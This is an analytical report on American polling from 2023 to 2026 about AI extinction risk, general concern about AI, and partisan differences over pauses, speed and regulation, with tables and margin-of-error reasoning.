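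If that quarter all come from the 27% who called extinction likely, only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two. That is roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else it was about one in 18. Believing that AI will probably wipe out humanity seems to have made almost no difference to whether a voter treated AI as a leading political issue. (The published percentages are rounded, so these fractions are approximate.)

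Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs said this was because the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Jain compared AI to abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, which protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but they gave little idea of how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling in 2022. Yank-Jacobs feared that AI would matter to voters in the same way only after a crisis.

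Another possible explanation is that many people who call extinction "likely" don't really expect it. That would fit the Yahoo/YouGov poll, in which many respondents accepted predictions that are hard to reconcile. Or people may expect extinction only in the distant future, or doubt that politicians can prevent it. The poll can't show which of these explanations is right.

In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 74% of voters thought AI would become a more important political issue, including 75% of Democrats and 69% of Republicans.

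Low salience helps explain how a partisan gap could open within a year or so. People who rarely think about an issue tend to hold their opinions on it loosely, so a modest change in what they hear can shift their answers. Low salience also limited how much the gap mattered for elections in mid-2026, because a Democrat who was somewhat concerned about extinction and a Republican who wasn't very concerned would usually both have been voting on other issues.

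## How large was the gap in autumn 2026, and which side moved?

In September 2026, liberals were 17 points more likely than conservatives to be concerned about AI ending the human race. Almost all of the change since 2023 was among liberals. Democrats and Republicans were 24 points apart on a question about how serious AI's risks are, but that question didn't mention extinction.

### Liberals rose and conservatives stood still

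YouGov's two sets of figures give these changes:

| Group | 2023 | September 2026 | Change | Approximate margin on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% | +19 | ±9 |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% | −1 | ±9 |
| Gap | −3 | +17 | +20 | ±12 |

The margins allow for weighting and are based on three assumptions: the 2023 figures come from the November poll, the 2026 sample was about 1,100 people (YouGov's usual size when it repeats this question), and each sample was 30% liberal and 30% conservative. If the 2023 figures come from the much larger April poll instead, the margins shrink to about 7 points for each group and 10 for the gap.

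The rise among liberals is about twice its margin of error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The measured change among conservatives is −1 point, which is compatible with anything from a real fall of 10 points to a rise of 8.

Some people probably did start or stop calling themselves liberal, but that can't plausibly explain most of the 19-point rise in worry among liberals. If nobody had changed their mind about AI, roughly a fifth of liberals would have had to be unconcerned people who left the group and were replaced by concerned people. Liberals are a bit under 30% of adults, so about 5% of all adults would have had to leave and another 5% join, sorted almost perfectly by their fear of AI.

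Comparing 2023 with 2026 also leaves out the years in between. Republicans' concern fell by 8 points between YouGov's polls of March 2024 and March 2025. Most Republicans are conservatives, so conservatives' concern may well have fallen too and then recovered to 44%. In that case both liberals and conservatives became more worried after spring 2025, but liberals' concern rose much further. This is a guess, because the Republican dip could have been chance, and Republicans and conservatives aren't identical groups. It matters for explaining the gap, because a dip and recovery among conservatives would suggest that whatever alarmed liberals affected conservatives too, while a flat line would suggest that it didn't.

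### The rest of the country

About 40% of adults are moderates or unsure of their ideology. If this group's level of concern fell between that of conservatives and that of liberals, then between 49% and 56% of all adults were concerned about extinction from AI in September 2026. YouGov's highest earlier figure on this question was 46%, in April 2023. The national figure could have been 46% or lower only if at most about 37% of this group were concerned, a smaller share than among conservatives.

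Other pollsters' results also suggest that the rise went well beyond liberals. Quinnipiac University found 73% of people concerned about human survival in September 2026, 18 points more than Monmouth found in January 2023 (55%). If only liberals' concern had risen, by the 19 points that YouGov measured, the national figure would have gone up by only 5 or 6 points. If conservatives' concern had not changed, everyone else's would have had to rise by about 26 points on average to produce the 18-point national increase.

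The two questions are similar, but Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, which is easy to be somewhat concerned about. Its poll also followed a burst of news about rogue AI agents. These differences probably account for part of the 18-point rise. Even so, it's hard to explain a rise from 55% to 73% by a change among liberals alone.

"Liberals moved" correctly describes YouGov's two groups, but it may mislead about the country as a whole. If worry rose nearly as much among moderates as among liberals, conservatives are the unusual group, because their level of worry stayed the same while most other people became more worried.

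### The gap between the parties

The ideological gap of +17 is not a direct measure of the partisan gap. A little over half of Democrats call themselves liberals, and about three quarters of Republicans call themselves conservatives. Most of the others in both parties are moderates, whose views presumably differ less than those of liberals and conservatives.

If party made no difference among people of the same ideology, and about half of moderates were concerned, then about 55% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans would have been concerned, a gap of roughly +10 points. The gap stays between +9 and +11 if the share of moderates who were concerned is anywhere from 44% to 61%. The true partisan gap is probably larger, because moderate Democrats likely differ somewhat from moderate Republicans.

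An estimate of about +10 is close to the +9 from YouGov's question about "a technology" at the start of 2026, so the +17 isn't good evidence that the parties moved further apart during the year.

Among the September polls, the clearest party split was on a broader question about the risks of AI. In a YouGov poll with *The Economist* on 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called those risks very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

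Even if the poll had reached only 300 people in each party, the 24-point gap would have had a margin of error of about 10 points. AP-NORC (2026), a larger poll from the following week, interviewed 2,140 adults from its probability panel on 24–28 September, including 1,066 Democrats and 669 Republicans, counting leaners. Its margins of error were 4.3 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans, which combine to about 6.4 for the gap between them. A 24-point gap would be well outside the margin of error in either poll, while a 5-point gap would be within it.

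Independents were 8 points below Democrats and 16 points above Republicans, so Republicans were the outlier. This is consistent with conservatives' level of worry staying the same while most other people became more worried, but a single poll can't show whose views changed. On the earlier question about technology ending the human race, independents were closer to Republicans than to Democrats.

Some of the 24 points may have nothing to do with catastrophe, because "the risks of AI" can mean lost jobs, deepfakes or data centres' electricity use as well as extinction.

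The gap over extinction was still modest by the standards of American politics. In YouGov's July 2026 poll for *The Economist*, 85% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans thought the United States was spending too much on the war in Iran, a gap of 57 points. The two sides' views on extinction also overlapped heavily. If you picked one liberal and one conservative at random from YouGov's September poll, there was about a 49% chance that both or neither were concerned, a 34% chance that only the liberal was, and a 17% chance that only the conservative was.

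### More people worried, or the same people worrying more?

Pollsters usually combine "very concerned" and "somewhat concerned" into one figure, which can hide a difference in intensity. For example, the figure could be the same for both parties even if far more Democrats than Republicans were "very concerned".

Democrats and Republicans seem to differ mostly in how serious they consider AI's general risks, rather than in whether they see any. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reported in July that 85.2% of Democrats, 84.2% of Republicans and 86.8% of independents considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. Two months later, the share choosing "very serious" in the Economist/YouGov poll differed by 24 points between the parties.

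One objection is that when about 85% of everyone agrees, there is little room for a gap. A simple model can test whether that is enough to explain the difference. Suppose worry about AI follows a bell curve in each party, with the same spread, and that people give a particular answer once their worry passes a certain level. The percentages then show how far apart the centres of the two curves are:

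distance = Φ⁻¹(p_D) − Φ⁻¹(p_R)

Here p_D and p_R are the shares of Democrats and Republicans giving the answer. Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Unlike the gap in percentage points, the distance doesn't shrink just because almost everyone or almost no one gives the answer.

| Date in 2026 | Poll | Answer | Democratic side | Republican side | Gap | Distance |
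|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 February–1 March | YouGov | Very concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 16% | 13% | +3 | 0.13 |
| 18 February–1 March | YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned about the same | 46% | 37% | +9 | 0.23 |
| July (published) | University of Wisconsin–Madison | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85.2% | 84.2% | +1 | 0.04 |
| September (published) | YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 61% (liberals) | 44% (conservatives) | +17 | 0.43 |
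| 18–21 September | Economist/YouGov | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | +24 | 0.63 |

In the Wisconsin survey, 84% of Republicans called AI at least somewhat risky. If the parties had been 0.63 apart there, about 95% of Democrats would have said the same. The limited room above 84% would therefore have cut a 24-point gap to about 11 points, but not to 1.

Three things could explain the rest. The parties may have moved apart between July and September. Democrats who already thought AI risky may have become much more alarmed while the others stayed relaxed, which would violate the model's assumption that both curves have the same spread. The wording could also matter, since calling a risk "very serious" is partly a judgement about how much attention it deserves. The table's figures are single readings from different pollsters, so they aren't enough to separate these explanations.

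On extinction, however, the gap appears in the total share concerned, meaning that more liberals than conservatives were concerned at all. In YouGov's survey on technology, the parties also differed more in the total share concerned than in the share who were "very concerned", partly because few people in either party chose the top answer. In the model, the distances of 0.23 and 0.13 are too close to tell apart in a sample of that size, but the survey has no evidence that Democrats' extra worry was concentrated among the very worried.

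It makes sense that the two kinds of question give different results. Almost everyone already accepts that AI carries some risk, so the parties can only disagree about how much. But close to half the country isn't concerned about extinction, and a moderate increase in worry moves many people from "not very concerned" to "somewhat concerned".

By the end of September, Quinnipiac found that 38% of adults nationally were very concerned about a threat to human survival and 35% were somewhat concerned, while 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. Just over half of those who were concerned chose the top answer, compared with about two in five in YouGov's April 2023 poll. The pollsters and questions differ, but the increase is consistent with worry having deepened as well as spread.

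### Machines acting on their own

YouGov's extinction question covers both machines that escape control and people who misuse them, so neither the +17 nor the +24 gap is specifically about loss of control.

Two September polls asked about autonomous AI directly. CBS News found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac made people choose, and only 33% picked autonomous agents over human misuse. (Another 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would do harm.)

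These results are compatible because the CBS poll let people say they worried about machines acting alone without ranking that fear against others. In the Quinnipiac poll, someone who feared both machines and people had to pick one, and most picked people. The 33% is therefore a poor estimate of how many Americans fear a loss of control, and probably much too low.

Most adults had these concerns, which limits how partisan they could be. About 30% of adults call themselves Republicans. With 73% of all adults concerned about human survival, fewer than half of Republicans could have been concerned only if more than 83% of Democrats and independents were. That is possible but less likely, so most Republicans were probably at least somewhat concerned when Quinnipiac asked about a potential threat, even though only 44% of conservatives were concerned when YouGov asked about the end of the human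 race.

Other polls that month also found widespread worry. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported one such result mid-month, and AP-NORC found agreement across the parties that AI was developing too fast. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. That 7-point gap is within its margin of error of about 8 points. A few days later, the Economist/YouGov poll found a 24-point gap. The question asked evidently made a large difference to how divided Americans appeared.

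### One month's readings

All of these autumn readings come from September, which was an unusual month. Leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown and Donald Trump was resisting one (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Alarming news can raise concern for a few weeks, and if Democrats reacted to it more strongly than Republicans, some of the gap may have faded afterwards. Only later polls with the same questions could show whether it did.

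The gap probably wasn't just a reaction to that month's news, though, since YouGov's technology survey had already found a gap more than six months earlier. The 24-point gap over "very serious" risks most needs replicating, because the closest earlier result, from July, showed parity between the parties on a milder answer.

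## Does general worry about AI show the same change?

Democrats have also become more worried about AI in general, relative to Republicans. In 2023, when the two parties were about equally worried about extinction, Republicans were 13 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By June 2025 that lead had disappeared, and in polls from 2026 Democrats are usually the more worried party.

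### AI in daily life, 2021 to 2025

Pew Research Center has the longest series. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the share of all adults who were "more concerned than excited" in each of six surveys. The party figures come mainly from Anderson and Bishop's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), which counts people who lean toward a party as part of it.

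| Dates | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 31% | about 46% | about −15 |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | – | – | negative |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | – | – | negative |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | – | – | – |

The Republican figure for 2021 is approximate because it is based on a report by the technology news site Tech Brew (2025) that Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be concerned. For 2022 and 2024, Anderson and Bishop say only that Republicans were more concerned than Democrats. Pew also worded the question differently in 2021, asking about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explaining what they were. The difference in wording probably mattered little, since the national figure was almost the same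 a year later with the new wording.

At first, worry grew by similar amounts in both parties, rising 15 points among Democrats and about 13 among Republicans from 2021 to 2023. Nearly all of the national rise came in the eight months after December 2022, when ChatGPT was new.

Over the next two years, Republicans' concern fell by 9 points while Democrats' rose by 5, so nearly two thirds of the 14-point shift in the gap came from Republicans. Because the two changes mostly cancelled out, the national figure fell only from 52% to 50%.

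A shift of this size is unlikely to be due to chance. Pew interviewed 5,023 adults from its probability panel in June 2025, which gives the partisan gap a margin of error of about 3 points. Even if the 2023 sample was no larger, the margin on the change would be about 5 points.

### "Agreement" and "division"

Mahoning Matters covered the June 2025 result under the headline *Divided Americans agree on one issue — AI — for the first time* (2025), and Tech Brew called it a rare consensus. Less than a year later, YouGov found that Democrats were more worried than Republicans about a technology ending humanity. By September 2026 it was reporting a widening gap between liberals and conservatives, with liberals more worried.

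These stories describe much the same shift. Pew's gap moved 14 points towards Democrats, from −13 to +1, and YouGov's ideological gap moved 20 points towards liberals, from −3 to +17. Pew's result looks like agreement because Republicans began much more worried and Pew happened to ask just as Democrats were overtaking them. Mahoning Matters itself described the parties as moving in opposite directions to reach their consensus.

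Most of the change in Pew's series came from Republicans, who became less worried, while most of the change in YouGov's came from liberals, who became more worried. The dates explain at least some of this difference, because Pew's party figures stop in June 2025 and the rise in worry among YouGov's liberals could have come mostly after that.

Pew's figures also make an uncertain YouGov result more believable. YouGov found that Republicans' concern about extinction fell 8 points between March 2024 and March 2025. Pew, with a much larger sample, found a 9-point fall in Republicans' general worry about AI over an overlapping period. Republicans therefore probably did become less worried about AI between 2023 and 2025, and this probably affected their answers on extinction too.

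It's unclear whether general worry shifted before fear of extinction did. YouGov's partisan gap on extinction was only +3 in March 2025, which suggests a smaller change than Pew's. But with a margin of error of about 10 points, the result is also compatible with a 14-point shift from −3 to +11.

### The missing party split for June 2026

In June 2026, 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI, 37% felt both equally and 9% were more excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks this result down by age but not by party.

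The national figure still limits what the gap could have been. If concern rose by the same 2 points in both parties, the gap stayed at +1. If the whole rise came from Democrats, who, counting leaners, are a little under half of adults, about 55% of them were concerned and the gap was +5. If the gap kept widening at its 2023–2025 pace of 7 points a year, it reached about +8. But that pace came mainly from Republicans becoming less worried. If that had continued, Democrats' concern would have had to rise faster than before for the national figure to rise.

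The age figures don't help much in explaining this. Concern rose from 47% to 55% in a year among adults under 30, but fell from 52% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Young adults lean Democratic, but they are a minority in both parties, so these changes alone would probably widen the gap between the parties by only about one percentage point.

### Harm, risk and favourability

In March 2026, Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults whether AI would do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. Among Democrats, 59% said more harm, compared with 58% of independents and 52% of Republicans. The 7-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is just within its margin of error of roughly 8 points.

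The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether AI's impact on the United States over the next 10 years would be positive or negative. In February and March, 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans expected a negative impact. By June and July, the figures were 41% and 36%. Each gap has a margin of error of about 7 points, so neither gap alone is clear evidence that Democrats were more pessimistic. But Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people both times, and the gap showed no sign of widening over those four months.

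Democrats and Republicans were more clearly divided when Fox News asked registered voters in April whether they had a favourable opinion of AI. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reported that 53% of Republicans had a favourable opinion, while 61% of Democrats and 64% of independents had an unfavourable one. At most 47% of Republicans can have had an unfavourable opinion, so the share was at least 14 points higher among Democrats, about twice the margin of error for that gap.

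The University of Wisconsin survey, in which 84% to 87% of each party group saw at least some risk to society, was published in summer 2026 but conducted in October 2025 (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*). The parties therefore had eleven months to move apart before September 2026, when the Economist/YouGov poll found a 24-point gap on whether AI's risks are "very serious".

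Their full table also shows that similar shares of each group were highly worried: 48.7% of Democrats, 49.5% of independents and 47.0% of Republicans chose one of the two highest of the five risk ratings. These shares were far enough from 0% and 100% that a large gap between the parties was possible. Democrats were also about as likely as Republicans to consider AI at least somewhat beneficial for society. The ratings in the report's table add up to 75.5% for Democrats and 75.6% for Republicans, although its summary gives 84.2% for Republicans.

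| Dates | Poll | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–16 October 2025 | Eom and colleagues | AI is in the top two risk categories for society | 48.6% | 48.7% | 47.0% | +2 |
| 17 February–20 March 2026 | Annenberg | AI's impact on the US will be negative | 42% | 45% | 38% | +7 |
| 19–23 March 2026 | Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% | 59% | 52% | +7 |
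| 19–23 March 2026 | Quinnipiac University | Very concerned about AI | 38% | 49% | 28% | +21 |
| 17–20 April 2026 | Fox News, reported by Balara | Unfavourable opinion of AI | 54% | 61% | at most 47% | at least +14 |
| 16 June–19 July 2026 | Annenberg | AI's impact on the US will be negative | 39% | 41% | 36% | +5 |

### Why "very concerned" divides the parties more

The table's widest gap comes from Quinnipiac's question about how concerned people were about AI in general. It is close to the 24-point gap the Economist/YouGov poll found six months later, which makes it less likely that September's unusual news produced that result.

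Among the same Quinnipiac respondents, the gap was +21 on being "very concerned" and +7 on harm in daily life. This may be partly because people can worry about AI's effects on others. Among Democrats, 78% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 61% of Republicans, a gap of +17. But when Annenberg asked about the impact on the whole country that same month, the gap was only 7 points, although counting leaners may have reduced it.

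Democrats might also have become quicker to say they are concerned about AI without expecting much more harm from it than Republicans do. Quinnipiac's results fit that explanation, but they also fit a real difference in how severe each side expects the harm to be, since people who expect minor problems and people who expect a disaster can both answer "more harm than good".

Doubts about AI's reliability don't seem to explain why Democrats are more concerned. When Quinnipiac asked how often people could trust information generated by AI, 28% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans said "hardly ever."

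### Did Republicans start worrying again?

Republicans' falling concern explains most of the shift in Pew's surveys up to 2025, but most of the evidence suggests that their concern didn't keep falling after that.

In Quinnipiac polls, the share of adults who said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Republicans probably became more negative too, because if they had already been at 52% in the first poll, the share among everyone else would have had to rise from about 41% to nearly 60%. Some of the 11-point rise may come from people making up their minds, because the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%.

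Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a similar turn in a survey series run with Bentley University. The share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Gallup breaks down the answers to that question by age, but its party comparison covers trust in businesses to use AI responsibly. Republicans trusted businesses most, but the share with at least some trust fell from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest drop of any political group. Trust in businesses isn't a direct measure of worry about AI, but the drop suggests that Republicans are no longer becoming more comfortable with it.

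Fox News asks registered voters how concerned they are about AI without asking them to weigh concern against excitement. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that 63% were extremely or very concerned in December 2025, up 7 points in two years. The rise was 13 points among liberals, 11 among independents and 10 among Democrats. If each party made up about two fifths of the voters, concern among Republicans would have risen by only about 2 points. By March 2026 the overall figure was 66%, and Fox News again listed Democrats and liberals among the groups with the biggest increases since 2023.

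Fox found a small rise among Republicans over roughly the period in which Pew found a fall. The difference could be because the surveys asked different questions. A Republican who is as worried as before but has become more excited would move from "more concerned" to "equally concerned and excited" in Pew's survey, but give the same answer in Fox's.

Republicans seem to be still warming to AI in one poll from May 2026, in which 44% said their opinion of it had become more positive in the past year, according to Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026). But 35% of Democrats said the same, although the repeated questions show no sign of Democrats as a whole becoming more positive. People are not very good at remembering what they thought a year ago, and those who have started using a chatbot may say they feel more positive because it is useful. The same survey's ranking of company reputations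 is better evidence because it compares separate years. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the parties had roughly the same view of AI companies in 2024, but Democrats' view was far worse by 2026.

### General worry and belief in catastrophe

Age differences are the clearest sign that questions about general concern and questions about extinction measure different things. In Pew's 2023 survey, 42% of adults under 30 and 61% of those aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI. But when YouGov asked about extinction that April, under-30s were twice as likely as the oldest group to be concerned. Over the next two years, the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited rose by 5 points, while the share concerned about extinction fell by 33 points.

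The two kinds of worry have moved together more recently. Since spring 2025, young adults have become more concerned on Pew's and Gallup's questions and on YouGov's question about technology ending humanity. In Gallup's surveys, the share of young adults seeing more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%.

The Wisconsin survey gives another reason to think that much general worry isn't about catastrophe. Almost half of adults (48.6%) put AI's risk to society in the top two categories, but only 24.1% rated the risk to themselves that high. Since human extinction would kill the respondent too, at least 24.5% of adults, about half of those who saw a high risk to society, were probably thinking of something else, or of a catastrophe after their own lifetime. The questionnaire may have encouraged this by introducing AI with examples such as self-driving cars and apps that recommend films, though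 it also mentioned military uses.

Concern about jobs is an obvious alternative explanation. McClain and Park report that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and that job loss was already one of the main reasons for concern in 2021. In the April Fox News poll, voters were asked whether AI helped or hurt in six areas, and they were most negative about privacy (63% said it hurt) and job creation (56%).

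Pew's question can also miss people who fear a catastrophe. Pew asks whether people are more concerned or more excited about AI, so someone who thinks AI might cure most diseases but might also end the human race could reasonably answer "equally concerned and excited".

Despite these limits, general questions can help test one explanation for the change on extinction, which is that liberals have come to dislike AI and now say yes to any question about its dangers. Republicans were more negative about AI in 2023, so if dislike of AI translated directly into fear of extinction, they should also have been clearly more afraid of extinction. They weren't, and differences between pollsters' methods can't be the whole reason, because YouGov's June 2023 poll put both questions to the same respondents. The gap was −11 on whether AI's effects on society were negative and +1 on whether extinction risk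 should be a global priority.

General dislike of AI could still plausibly explain part of the change. From 2023 to early 2026, the partisan gap on general questions moved from about −13 to about +7 (on Pew's question and then on Annenberg's and Quinnipiac's), while the gap on extinction moved from around zero to +9. This would happen if about half of any change in general feeling carried over to extinction, but it would also happen if Democrats had heard more about both kinds of danger. A poll that asked the same people both questions, before and after their general opinion of AI changed, could help distinguish between these explanations.

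## Do the parties' voters still agree on what should be done?

Most Democrats and most Republicans still want rules for AI and want people to stay in control of it. They disagree much more about speed. In September 2026, the partisan gap was +22 points on whether AI was developing too fast, and Harris's voters were 14 points more likely than Trump's to favour a pause and 10 points more likely to think AI might destroy humanity. The gap on whether AI needs rules ranged from zero to +24 points in 2026 polls, depending on the question.

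These are four separate judgements, and a person can accept some and reject others without contradicting themselves. Someone who thinks AI could be catastrophic may want safety tests but think a slowdown would do more harm than good.

### The danger and a pause

The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for the news outlet Politico on 13–15 September. The poll asked about both the danger and a pause, so it can help show whether disagreement about one has carried over to the other. The Express Tribune reported that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 20% who called the risk significant and 17% who thought destruction almost certain. Among Harris voters, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters.

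If the poll included about 600 voters for each candidate, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points after allowing for weighting, so it is probably not due to chance.

Landymore (2026) reported in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that the most pessimistic respondents, the "almost certain" group, split evenly between Harris and Trump voters. Nearly all of the gap must therefore come from people who saw a moderate or significant risk.

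Asked about pausing AI development, 48% of adults said AI was "good enough" and that development should stop for now to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue because of the benefits. Harris voters favoured a pause by 58% to 28%. Trump voters were almost evenly divided, at 44% to 40%.

Fewer Trump voters than Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk (60% against 70%), and fewer backed a pause (44% against 58%). Landymore's conclusion that Americans largely agree about the threat but are split on how to tackle it is therefore only partly right. If everyone who backed a pause also saw at least a moderate risk, then a pause had the support of 83% of the Harris voters who saw that risk and 73% of the Trump voters who did. Had the two rates been the same, at 83%, about 50% of all Trump voters would have backed a pause. So about 8 points of the 14-point gap in support come from the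 difference over the danger. The other 6 come from different views of the remedy among voters who saw the risk, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

Democratic voters are now more likely than Republican voters to support an AI pause, the reverse of 2023. In June that year, YouGov found that 57% of Biden's voters and 70% of Trump's favoured a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support has since barely changed among Democratic voters, at 58%, but is 26 points lower among Trump voters, at 44%.

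The 2023 question described a short, limited pause, while the 2026 question gave no end date, and that difference alone might have lowered support. But it should have lowered support among Democrats too, so either Trump voters turned against a pause or Democratic voters became supportive enough to offset the less attractive wording. In both cases, the two groups' views shifted considerably relative to each other.

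A choice between pausing and continuing also leaves out the people who want something in between. When Quinnipiac University offered four options later that month, 30% of adults wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

### Speed

AP-NORC asked adults about the speed of AI development on 24–28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% of adults held this view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The 22-point gap between the parties is more than three times its margin of error. Only 8% of adults thought development was too slow.

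The gap between the parties was much smaller at the start of the summer. In an Economist/YouGov poll from 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026).

Some of the difference between the two polls comes from people who weren't sure. Nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion, while almost a tenth of Democrats in the YouGov poll didn't. Leaving out people who weren't sure raises the YouGov figures to about 77% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans. The Democratic figure is then almost identical to AP-NORC's, and the Republican figure is 16 points higher. As with the pause, Republicans seem to account for most of the change.

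The comparison is still rough. The two pollsters recruit and classify people differently, and far more of AP-NORC's respondents said "too slow" (8%, compared with 1% in the YouGov poll). Excluding people who were unsure, the gap changed by 14 points. If YouGov interviewed about 500 people in each party, the margin of error on that change is about 10 points, so the change is probably real but could be quite small.

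Republicans became more relaxed about some aspects of AI's growth but more opposed to new data centres in their area. In Annenberg's surveys, the share of Republicans opposed rose from 39% in February and March to 54% in June and July. Opposition among Democrats rose from 57% to 69%. A Republican may object to a nearby data centre because of noise or electricity bills and still think AI is developing at about the right pace.

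Democrats may say "too fast" for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. In the summer survey, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to be bad for the environment, a gap almost as large as the one on speed. AP-NORC also found Democrats more likely to want the government to minimise AI's environmental harm.

### Rules

The parties' voters agree most clearly that AI should stay under human control. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure this, and Labow reported similar shares in both parties. Democrats and Republicans were also about equally likely to give high priority to protecting workers.

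The parties seem much further apart in Annenberg's two surveys, which asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. But majorities of both parties said "too little", a point the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) stressed when it published the first results.

| | Democrats, Feb–March | Republicans, Feb–March | Democrats, June–July | Republicans, June–July |
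|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | 77% | 53% | 80% | 58% |
| About right | 13% | 38% | 12% | 31% |
| Too much | 9% | 7% | 8% | 9% |

The gap on "too little" was +24 in the first survey and +22 in the second, each with a margin of error of about 7 points. Among all adults, the share rose from 65% to 68%, which is within the margin of error even when Annenberg tracks the same individuals. (The independents' figure is less reliable. It was 72% in Annenberg's original spring report and 61% after Annenberg sorted respondents into parties differently.)

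Fewer than one in ten people in either party thought the government had gone too far in regulating AI. The disagreement is between those who want more regulation and those content with current rules. The share of Republicans content with current rules fell between the two surveys.

Democrats are more pessimistic about AI than Republicans, but this explains little of the gap between them on regulation. In the spring survey, 83% of people who expected AI to have a very negative impact on the country said the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive one. If answers depended only on these expectations, about 68% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans would have said "too little", a gap of 5 points instead of the actual 24. The calculation relies on broad answer categories and a question about AI's general impact, so fear of catastrophe specifically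 could play a larger role. Still, Democrats and Republicans with similar expectations of AI evidently gave different answers about regulation.

A likely reason is that the question asks people to judge the government. When the same survey asked whether Harris would have regulated AI better or worse than Trump, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said better. A Republican who wants strict rules may hesitate to say that a government led by Trump has done too little.

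Questions about the rules themselves usually produce smaller gaps:

- **Public protection.** A Fox News poll in May asked registered voters whether regulation should put protecting the public or promoting innovation first. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reported that 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose the public.
- **Strict regulation.** Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans in favour, in an opt-in survey of 5,154 adults in July. The parties had by then switched places on how much confidence they had in AI.
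- **Specific safeguards.** In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 72% of each party wanted mandatory safety tests before release, according to Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*. A guaranteed off switch had the support of 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans. The parties were only a point apart (84% and 83%) on not building systems until people can control them.

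AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) calls such partisan differences negligible. Its questions make rules such as requiring an off switch easy to accept, because they don't mention possible drawbacks. But Fox News and Rutgers, which aren't advocacy groups, found similarly small gaps of 5 or 6 points.

Giving the government a larger role probably divides voters more. The institute also found that 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before their release, according to the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. That 12-point gap is far smaller than the 34-point gap Monmouth found in 2023 for a new federal agency. But reviewing a few advanced models is a more modest proposal, so the smaller gap doesn't show that Republicans now support a regulator.

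There is little sign that the agreement has weakened since September's arguments about a slowdown, though most of these polls came before them. The September poll *Trump and AI* found a 7-point gap on putting safety ahead of innovation, almost the same as Fox News found in May on a similar question, and 86% of adults told Quinnipiac that month that they supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development.

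### The same fear and a Chinese lead

A slowdown, unlike an off switch, might let China overtake the United States. Republicans give this risk more weight than Democrats do. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. This 20-point gap is about as large as the gap on speed, but in the opposite direction.

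Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say that China was already ahead in the AI race, by 43% to 30%, so Republicans don't care more about the race because they think America is losing. AP-NORC found that Republicans ranked economic growth and competing with countries like China higher than Democrats did. Similar shares of the two parties wanted the government to give innovation high priority, so Republicans don't seem to value it more for its own sake.

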